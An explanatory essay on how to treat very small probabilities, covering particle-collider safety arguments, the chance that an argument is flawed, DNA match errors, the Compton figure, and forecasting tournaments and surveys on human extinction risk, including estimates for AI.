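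Dar and colleagues called their limit "fool-proof" and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a yearly limit of 2 × 10^-9 adds up to 100% over that time. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) pointed out that the limit was therefore compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that period. He also calculated that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths over the planned ten years of operation, though the true risk could have been zero.

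Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. For the overall probability to stay near 2 × 10^-9, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Several of the steps were open to doubt. Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways around the limit. Dar and colleagues had assumed that strangelets moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light would survive collisions with hydrogen. Their limit depends on the cube of that speed, so if strangelets survive only up to a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit is a thousand times weaker. Kent also noted that a strangelet with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years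 might last long enough to cause a disaster on Earth but not to end up in a star.

He argued that anyone who claims a limit this low needs at least as much confidence in every assumption behind it. But physicists had other reasons to think RHIC was safe. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued from basic physics that negatively charged strange matter was very unlikely to be stable and that RHIC could hardly produce strangelets of any kind. Those reasons would still count if the supernova argument failed, though Kent warned that the two arguments shared some theoretical assumptions.

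### A correction that needed correcting

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a different flaw, which was that many safety arguments relied on the Earth's long survival without allowing for the selection effect. The supernova limit is largely unaffected, because people could have seen distant stars explode. The effect is more serious for vacuum decay, another disaster physicists had considered. If empty space could fall into a state of lower energy, a violent collision might start a bubble of the new state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see the bubble coming, so seeing intact stars would not be evidence against vacuum decay.

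Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached them. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that natural collisions would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom divided their limit by 1,000 to get a yearly accelerator risk below 10^-12.

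Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their correction contained a fundamental error. A late formation date is evidence only against disasters that could also have prevented the planet from forming, and an asteroid or a strangelet can destroy only a planet that already exists. The objection has less force for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the gas that forms the planet. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. He wrote that on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, the factor was only ten, which would raise the limit to 10^-10.

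Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent and two others for finding loopholes in the first version of their paper. In 2015, Kent added corrections to his 2003 critique. These specialists were writing about the possible end of the world and read one another's work closely, but they still made mistakes far more often than one time in a billion.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started near Geneva in 2008, the public mainly feared that it would create microscopic black holes. It could do so only if gravity is much stronger at very short distances than standard theory predicts, as some theories with extra dimensions of space propose. The simple cosmic-ray argument again had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made by the collider might stay.

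Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three separate arguments for safety in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They wrote that by far the most likely outcome is that such a black hole would evaporate almost instantly. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes radiate energy, and others have since derived the result in several ways. More generally, quantum theory implies that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would prevent these black holes from decaying.

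Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this was wrong and the black holes were stable. Most would start with an electric charge, which would slow them down as they passed through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones that cosmic rays produce, and the Sun would stop the rest. Both have survived for billions of years, which suggests that such black holes are harmless. This argument would fail if black holes lost their charge quickly without evaporating. They knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, because the two processes follow from similar quantum principles.

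Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that the black holes were both stable and neutral. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar strength to the stronger form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the Solar System. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have created black holes that destroyed dense stars, yet many of these stars have survived for more than a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so no distance would put the Earth in danger. For this part, they assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

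Ord and colleagues thought this a much stronger safety case because each argument applies even if the one before it is wrong. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. The first two are not independent, since both rely on the quantum theory of black holes. If the second had a 1 in 2 chance of being wrong when the first was, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 20,000. The third argument relies mainly on well-tested physics at larger scales and on the ages of stars, so it adds more protection than another argument about evaporation would.

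Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the case was complete. If the machine's operators could accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A commenter on a web forum replied that the theory that predicted these black holes also predicted their evaporation. If that theory is wrong, most likely no black holes would form. This is a good reason to put the chance of disaster given a flaw well below 0.15%, though the danger would remain if the theory were right about how black holes form but wrong about how they evaporate.

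Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. The article argues that such a number is not robust, because the probability that it is wrong is much higher than the probability it describes. The published case, which gives three arguments and no number, is easier to believe.

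### DNA matches

Courts face the same problem with DNA evidence. A forensic scientist may testify that the chance of an unrelated person sharing the DNA profile from a crime scene is one in a billion. That figure assumes that the laboratory tested the right samples and kept them clean. Suppose something goes wrong in 1 test in 1,000, and 1 in 10 of those mistakes makes an innocent suspect appear to match. The chance of a false match is then

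10^-9 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 1 in 10,000

This is 100,000 times the figure the jury heard. A more detailed DNA profile could lower the stated probability to one in a trillion, but it would not change this larger figure.

In 2011, British police charged a man with a rape in Manchester after a laboratory reported a DNA match of about one in a billion. He spent months in custody. Phone records then indicated that he had been in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away, and an investigation found that the laboratory had reused a plastic tray that contained his DNA from an unrelated case.

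Laboratory errors are frequent enough to count, but nobody can measure the error rate of arguments about strangelets that way. The Netherlands Forensic Institute recorded its quality failures between 2008 and 2012. Its staff caught most contamination before a report went out, but in a few cases discovered a crucial error only afterwards. A defendant can also ask a second laboratory to repeat the test, which protects against a mix-up at the first one, provided the original sample is clean.

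### Three in a million

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People often quote a probability of three in a million for this and attribute it to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project.

The source is the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton in the *American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. According to Kent, Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that calculation showed it was slightly less. So three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, and the interview gave no exact figure for the risk itself.

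The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the technical argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, the year after the test. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that would escape as radiation, and found that the losses would always be greater. Kent found nothing in the report resembling a probability of catastrophe, and no result from which to calculate one. The physicists did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In terms of the formula, they acknowledged that P(not A) was above zero but didn't try to estimate it. Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo at the same laboratory overlooked an important reaction.

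In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, about the three-in-a-million figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thought Compton probably did give the figure, since he apparently never corrected Buck's account. The evidence is thin either way, since it consists of one magazine interview and a second-hand message from a colleague four decades later.

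The figure reappeared in 2025, when Max Tegmark and three co-authors at MIT proposed that companies developing advanced AI should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of it. Tegmark estimated that probability at about 90%. *The Guardian* reported the proposal and gave Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of three in a million. No careful calculation from 1945 that companies could imitate has come to light, although the name suggests there was one.

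### Guessing what happens if the argument fails

The formula requires a value for P(X|not A), and critics object that nobody knows this value. In the comments on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, one reader imagined publishing a paper showing that a pink unicorn won't impale him. Even if 1 paper in 10,000 is wrong, he wrote, that doesn't give him a 1 in 10,000 chance of being impaled. Another reader complained that the method multiplies unknowable numbers and gets uninformative answers.

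The unicorn example is consistent with the formula. A flaw in the paper would leave the reader with every other reason to doubt that unicorns exist, so P(X|not A) is close to zero. The complaint about unknowable numbers is harder to answer. For a stated probability of one in a billion, the overall probability depends heavily on both guesses:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Disaster 1 in 10 if flawed | Disaster 1 in 1,000 if flawed | Disaster 1 in a million if flawed |
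|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

These answers span almost six orders of magnitude, so the formula can't improve on a report's figure without evidence about the two inputs. But it does show what a person must believe to use the report's figure unchanged. Only the bottom two entries in the last column are within a factor of about two of one in a billion, and both require confidence that the disaster is extremely unlikely even without the report's argument.

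A second complaint is that the method would forbid almost everything. Another of Schneier's readers imagined the "pencilet", a pencil that turns the whole universe into pencils when someone drops it. He put the chance that physicists are wrong about this at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that pencilets are real if physicists are wrong at 1 in 10. With 6 billion people at risk, that gives an expected 60,000 deaths for each dropped pencil (the comment says millions).

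Ord and colleagues had anticipated the pencil parody. They argued that because nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The parody's large number comes from the 1 in 10, which has no evidence behind it. Colliders are a less clear case, because physicists have described how a disaster could happen. But not running a collider could also be harmful. One commenter suggested that humanity's survival might someday depend on technology that the LHC had made possible.

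Sandberg was less confident in a blog post written as Anders3 (2008) than in the joint paper. He wrote that the set of barely possible risks is so large and fuzzy that "we no longer have a rational way of telling what we can safely ignore". The cancelling argument works for pencils, where the risks on each side are equally mysterious, but it gives no rule for deciding when a described mechanism is plausible enough that the risks no longer cancel.

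The method also applies to itself, since the paper by Ord and colleagues might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In the one-in-a-billion example, the overall probability would then be

0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

This is ten times lower than their answer but still about a hundred times higher than the report's, so even a reader who strongly doubts the method has to accept about two of the three factors of ten in the correction.

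### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point about near-certainties in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence from outside the argument should be lower, because programmers introduce bugs and website staff mix up candidates more often than one time in a billion.

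If the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, and the election would be a coin toss in that case, the incumbent's chance falls to 99.5% and the challenger's rises from one in a billion to 1 in 200. The formula gives a weighted average of the stated probability and P(X|not A), so it always moves the stated figure towards the probability a person would give without the argument, raising tiny figures and lowering near-certainties. Tegmark's 90% would fall to 78% if there were a 20% chance that his argument is wrong and a 30% chance of losing control in that case. In the case of AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the worry about forbidding everything because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

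Strong evidence is needed to move far from an initial estimate, and a flaw in the model takes that evidence away. Alexander used an example to answer the objection that a flawed model is as likely to be too low as too high. A madman reports that an angel gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody would accept that figure on the grounds that its errors could go either way.

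An argument's reliability also limits how far it can lower a probability. Some forum members had argued from cosmic rays that the chance of an LHC disaster was as low as one in 10^25. Alexander answered that someone who is 99% sure of the argument can lower their earlier probability by at most a factor of 100. He also quoted a creationist who put the odds against a cell forming by chance at 10^4,478,296 to 1. Even if the arithmetic was right, the calculation assumed that the parts came together completely at random, which is not how biologists think life began.

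Alexander accepted that some tiny probabilities are justified, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning, because a flaw in the draw is as likely to raise that chance as to lower it. Some readers thought he had conceded too little. One had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, was guilty. (Italy's highest court cleared her in 2015.) He complained that people had pressed him to back down because the number sounded overconfident, not because they had found anything wrong with his reasons. He also worried that general warnings about overconfidence would lead people to give moderate probabilities to claims with no evidence.

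Alexander doubted that his critic could make a thousand such judgments and be wrong only once. To settle it, he suggested that they each answer many factual questions, state their confidence, and compare scores. He had just taken a similar test and missed 2 of the 10 questions on which he was 96% confident. Someone who is right on 96% of such questions would miss two or more out of 10 only about 6% of the time. Checking a claim to be right 999,999 times in a million would take millions of questions.

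## Asking people for tiny probabilities and scoring the answers

Many published probabilities of human extinction come from researchers asking people for estimates. This procedure, called elicitation, ranges from one survey question to months of organised debate. Beard and colleagues credit conservation biologists with important improvements in how to question experts, and intelligence analysts with a good record of forecasting events in the near future. Extinction is harder to ask about, because nobody gets feedback on their answers and few people have had to choose between one in a thousand and one in a million.

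### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related dangers.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the forecasting tournament worked. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

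The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, and the discussion below it adds figures for particular causes.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
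| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The extinction questions set the threshold at 5,000 survivors, a loss of 99.99994% from a population of 8 billion. One reader of the institute's later plans suspected that many forecasters had instead pictured a loss of 99% or 99.99%, which is much more likely.

Participants disagreed enormously, which can't be seen from the medians alone. On extinction caused by AI, the highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Seven of the 163 participants who answered that question, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. No evidence could change the mind of someone who really meant zero, because updating on evidence multiplies the earlier odds, and zero times anything is zero. Most of the seven had probably rounded down, but we can't tell from their answers whether they rounded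 from one in a million or one in a trillion.

The two groups were further apart for shorter periods. The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million, and the median AI expert put it at 1 in 5,000. This is a 200-fold difference, compared with an eightfold difference for 2100.

The organisers had expected debate to bring the forecasts together, but few people changed their minds. Participants later blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, points out that the two groups agreed on many short-run questions, even though they disagreed strongly about the extinction risks that those questions were supposed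 to help predict. Outcomes by 2030 will therefore do little to show which group is right about the risk of extinction by 2100.

Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to do so for nuclear war and biological threats. These dangers share some causes, such as conflict between great powers, but the pattern also suggests that a person's general outlook affects all their answers.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI also gave participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Some participants borrowed Carlsmith's chain of steps and filled in their own numbers. The experts' median of 3% is therefore weaker evidence than the median of 80 independent judgments would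 be.

### 5% or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When it asked them for a percentage, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give their own probabilities by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median probability of extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the original survey. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. One later analysis gives 1 in 30 million as the public's figure for extinction from all causes, but in the tournament's report that figure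 is for AI alone.

The first answer implies that human extinction this century is 15,000 times as likely as one person being killed by lightning, while the second implies that it is one-fiftieth as likely.

The institute introduced the "1 in X" format and the ten examples together, so nobody knows which of them mattered. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. Someone who wants to say 1 in 15 million has to type 0.0000067%. But the examples could also have lowered people's answers, by drawing attention to very rare events. One commenter on the institute's announcement expected the examples to matter more. Another replied that the format alone suggests a small number, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and other remote chances.

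A simple experiment could settle this by assigning people at random to four groups:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Original survey | Not tried |
| "1 in X" | Not tried | Follow-up survey |

A fifth group could answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

The institute's comparison also leaves open how much the format affects people who know the subject. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who had mostly formed their views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be much smaller and still be large. If the format lowered expert answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, an estimate of 3% would still become 1 in 330,000.

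Some evidence suggests that wording affects experts too, though much less. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland, but their answers differed by a factor of 750,000, while the AI researchers' differed by a factor of two.

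The public's median for AI was a similar share of its median for all causes in both formats, 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" format. People may therefore be better at comparing risks than at judging how large any of them is. But comparisons can also shift between surveys. In the tournament's percentage survey, the public's medians for extinction by 2100 from AI and from nuclear war were both 2%. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a different sample in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

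### Turning many answers into one

Even with a fixed set of answers, the result depends on how an analyst combines them. Suppose five people put the probability of a disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, one in a million and one in a billion. The median is 0.1%. The mean is 2.2%, and nine tenths of it comes from the first person.

A third method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The analyst multiplies the five people's odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability of about 1 in 15,500. The largest of the three summaries is more than 300 times the smallest.

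Each method is sensitive to different people's answers. If the most worried person raises their answer from 10% to 50%, the mean rises almost fivefold and the geometric mean rises by about half. If the least worried person lowers theirs from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the geometric mean falls by a factor of four and the mean hardly changes. The median stays the same in both cases. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts usually leave zeros out, which removes the most sceptical people from the sample.

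The table shows the average yearly risk from 2023 to 2100 under each of the three methods. It uses the tournament's published data for all participants together, leaving out the zeros.

| Cause of extinction | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 610 | 1 in 7,400 |
| AI | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 107,000 |
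| Natural causes except disease | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 2.1 million |

Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the correct probability should use the mean, for the same reason that an engineer with five possible failure rates should use their average. The geometric mean of the odds has the advantage that the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after combining its answers, because new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount multiplies their geometric mean by that amount too. The mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property.

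There is independent evidence that the mean for natural causes is too high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival so far to bound the natural extinction rate, and even their strict criterion excludes rates above 1 in 14,000 a year. The mean is higher than that, at 1 in 12,000 a year, even though it leaves out natural disease. About 70% of the mean comes from the highest answer, a roughly 50% chance of natural extinction by 2100. No such check exists for AI, so an analyst can't tell whether the people who raise the AI mean are mistaken or have understood something the others missed.

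The large number of participants can make a median look more certain than it is. The upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' median extinction forecast is only about twice the lower end. That interval describes how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters. It can be narrow even if every superforecaster is very unsure, and even if they are all wrong in the same direction.

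### What a score can detect

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with a scoring rule, usually the Brier score. In its simplest form, the Brier score for a forecast of p is p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does, and lower scores are better.

Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 10^-3 and another gives it 10^-6. If the event doesn't happen, they score 10^-6 and 10^-12, a difference of about one millionth. A forecaster who raises an ordinary forecast from 60% to 61%, for an event that then happens, improves their score by 0.0079. That is about 8,000 times the gain from correcting a tiny probability that was too high by a factor of 1,000. A participant who wants to win therefore has almost no reason to spend time on tiny probabilities.

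*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended a logarithmic rule instead. It scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher scores are better. If the event happens, the forecast of 10^-3 scores −6.9 and the forecast of 10^-6 scores −13.8. Someone who said zero gets minus infinity, which no later score can make up for, whereas under the Brier rule that person loses one point and can still win the tournament.

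The two rules can rank the forecasters differently. If the forecasters give the same answers to 3,000 similar questions and one of the events happens, the first forecaster's probability of 1 in 1,000 is three times the observed frequency, and the second's probability of 10^-6 is more than 300 times too low. The first forecaster scores much better under the logarithmic rule, but the second scores slightly better under the Brier rule, because 10^-6 is closer than 1 in 1,000 to the observed 1 in 3,000 in absolute terms.

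Testing forecasts of tiny probabilities takes thousands of questions, whichever scoring rule is used. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 questions without a single event to exclude a probability of 10^-3. With far fewer questions, there will probably be no events, whichever forecaster is right. Telling 10^-6 from 10^-9 in the same way would take about 3 million questions. The questions also have to be independent, but questions about AI, for example, tend to turn out the same way because many of them depend on how fast the technology advances.

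Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring to get feedback faster. The organisers divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. They can score those predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. In theory, each team's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer, since the other team should be doing the same.

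This method rewards people for knowing what others think. If both teams have read the same estimates or share a bias, they can predict each other perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Karger and colleagues call such measures imperfect proxies, to be trusted only when they also help predict real outcomes. In the tournament, the participants who predicted others' views best gave lower probabilities of extinction. This could mean that better forecasters see less danger, or just that people with ordinary views find it easier to predict what most others will say.

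Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the outcome. Extinction by 2030 can't be more likely than extinction by 2050, and extinction from any cause can't be less likely than extinction from one particular cause. Participants in the tournament recalled seeing forecasts that broke the first rule. Checks like these can discredit an answer, but a person's forecasts can be consistent even if every probability is a thousand times too high.

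### How finely people can judge

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much precision forecasters can use. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a world politics forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They rounded the forecasts more and more coarsely and checked when the scores got worse.

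The researchers rounded forecasts to three levels, for example, by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into three equal bins and replacing each forecast with the middle of its bin. This made the Brier scores 12% worse on average for all forecasters and 236% worse for superforecasters. With seven bins, the scores were 2% and 40% worse, respectively. The average superforecaster could use about 11 bins. This estimate is cautious because the researchers counted extra precision as useful only if removing it made the scores detectably worse.

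Eleven equal bins are each about nine percentage points wide, so one in a thousand and one in a million both fall into the lowest bin. The results are good evidence that skilled people can tell 20% from 35%, but they have little relevance to extinction forecasts. About 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1% and 99% to use the logarithmic scoring rule, and the change removed any information about smaller probabilities. The forecasts also had an average horizon of only 76 days.

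Rounding every forecast below about 14% to roughly 7% made the superforecasters' scores much worse. But for forecasters as a whole, scores on the typical question improved slightly, and under the logarithmic rule they improved by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters had evidently been too sure that unlikely events wouldn't happen.

Experts have a similar problem when they give ranges. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a method used in the Reactor Safety Study, in which an expert names one value they are 99% sure is too low and another they are 99% sure is too high. He warns that people are extremely prone to error when they do this. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, the true value fell outside such 98% ranges about 43% of the time. That is about twenty times the 2% error rate people thought they were describing, and 2% is already a large probability in extinction research.

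The error can go in either direction. Psychologists have found that people tend to ignore a very small probability until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight, so asking for an estimate can change the estimate people give.

In 2023, Morris described the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to test directly whether top forecasters can judge such probabilities. One test would check whether their answers contradict each other. Another would use simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probability because they built the simulation. The institute also wanted to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude and then the exact number. In 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*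 still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among work "coming soon".

Researchers could score people's estimates of tiny probabilities in simulated worlds, because they could run each simulation millions of times and count how often the event happens. These tests would show whether people can reason about a tiny probability when they understand the process that produces it, but people who estimate the chance of extinction also have to guess what that process is.

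### Betting on longshots

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money instead of a score, but their prices can still overstate small probabilities. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents roughly corresponds to a 5% probability. Gamblers have long tended to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found this bias on the US exchange Kalshi in *Makers and Takers* (2025), which covers more than 300,000 contracts. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average.

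Traders who notice that a price is too high often have little reason to correct it. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening within a year, and its contract costs 2 cents, twenty times too much. A trader can bet against it by putting up 98 cents, and will almost certainly get a dollar back a year later. That is a return of about 2%, which may be less than a savings account pays. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, the trader is better off putting it elsewhere, and the price stays at 2 cents. Many markets also don't allow prices below a cent or a tenth of a cent, so no price there can represent a chance of one in a million.

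The method fails completely for human extinction. A contract that pays out only if humans go extinct is worthless to a buyer, whatever the probability, because nobody would be alive to collect.

### Results up to 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known (counting each part of a question separately). AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected. Forecasting Research Institute figures show the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

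| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about one time in 43, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong. All four results together are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 0.2% probability of all four happening, and the superforecasters' forecasts would imply 0.003%, a ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so the real ratio is probably much smaller.

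The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Both groups did far better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened, and a forecaster who gives every rare disaster a probability of zero will score very well until one occurs.

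The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate ones, and the correlations were all close to zero.

The surprise about AI progress could still matter if the superforecasters' low probability of AI extinction came from expecting slow progress. When the institute asked them to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of AI extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%. That is still a third of the 3% that experts gave without that assumption, so most of the disagreement must come from something else, such as how likely advanced AI is to turn against people or to succeed in killing everyone.

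### Whether to use the numbers

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" in 2022, and argued that researchers should study extreme events with extreme value theory instead of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant for extreme events. The organisers deliberately chose questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, because forecasters can't learn from questions whose answers are nearly certain. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that training probably helps less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before it stops helping.

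But they also argued that Taleb can't avoid probabilities. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and dismissing a warning as frivolous means judging that the danger is very unlikely. If nobody makes such judgments, anyone with a frightening story can block any technology.

Tetlock and colleagues use signal detection theory, which compares how often forecasters raise the alarm for real threats and for harmless cases. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise the alarm for 16% of the harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters who catch the same share raise it for 31%. This is a large improvement when real threats are common. But if only 1 case in 1,000 is a real threat, just 1 in 320 of the superforecasters' alarms is genuine, compared with 1 in 620 for the ordinary forecasters. Taleb's doubts about using these skills for rare disasters are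 therefore justified, but he is wrong to dismiss the whole programme.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction by AI. They consider three ways to justify a forecast. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid, but there is no such theory of advanced AI. The third way is personal judgment, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. They argue that no one can have such a record for rare events, because overestimating their probability barely worsens a forecaster's score.

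The tournament supports much of their case. The two groups still disagreed after months of debate, accuracy on other questions didn't show which group to believe, and changing the format shifted the public's answer by almost six orders of magnitude.

Defenders of the forecasts mostly don't claim that they are accurate. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, has said that disagreements in such a complicated area are much harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to refer to. Two people may both call a risk "serious" when one means 20% and the other means 0.1%. Tetlock's reply to Taleb also applies here, because a government that ignores the risk of extinction from AI is treating it as very small, and that judgment has no better track record than the forecasts do.

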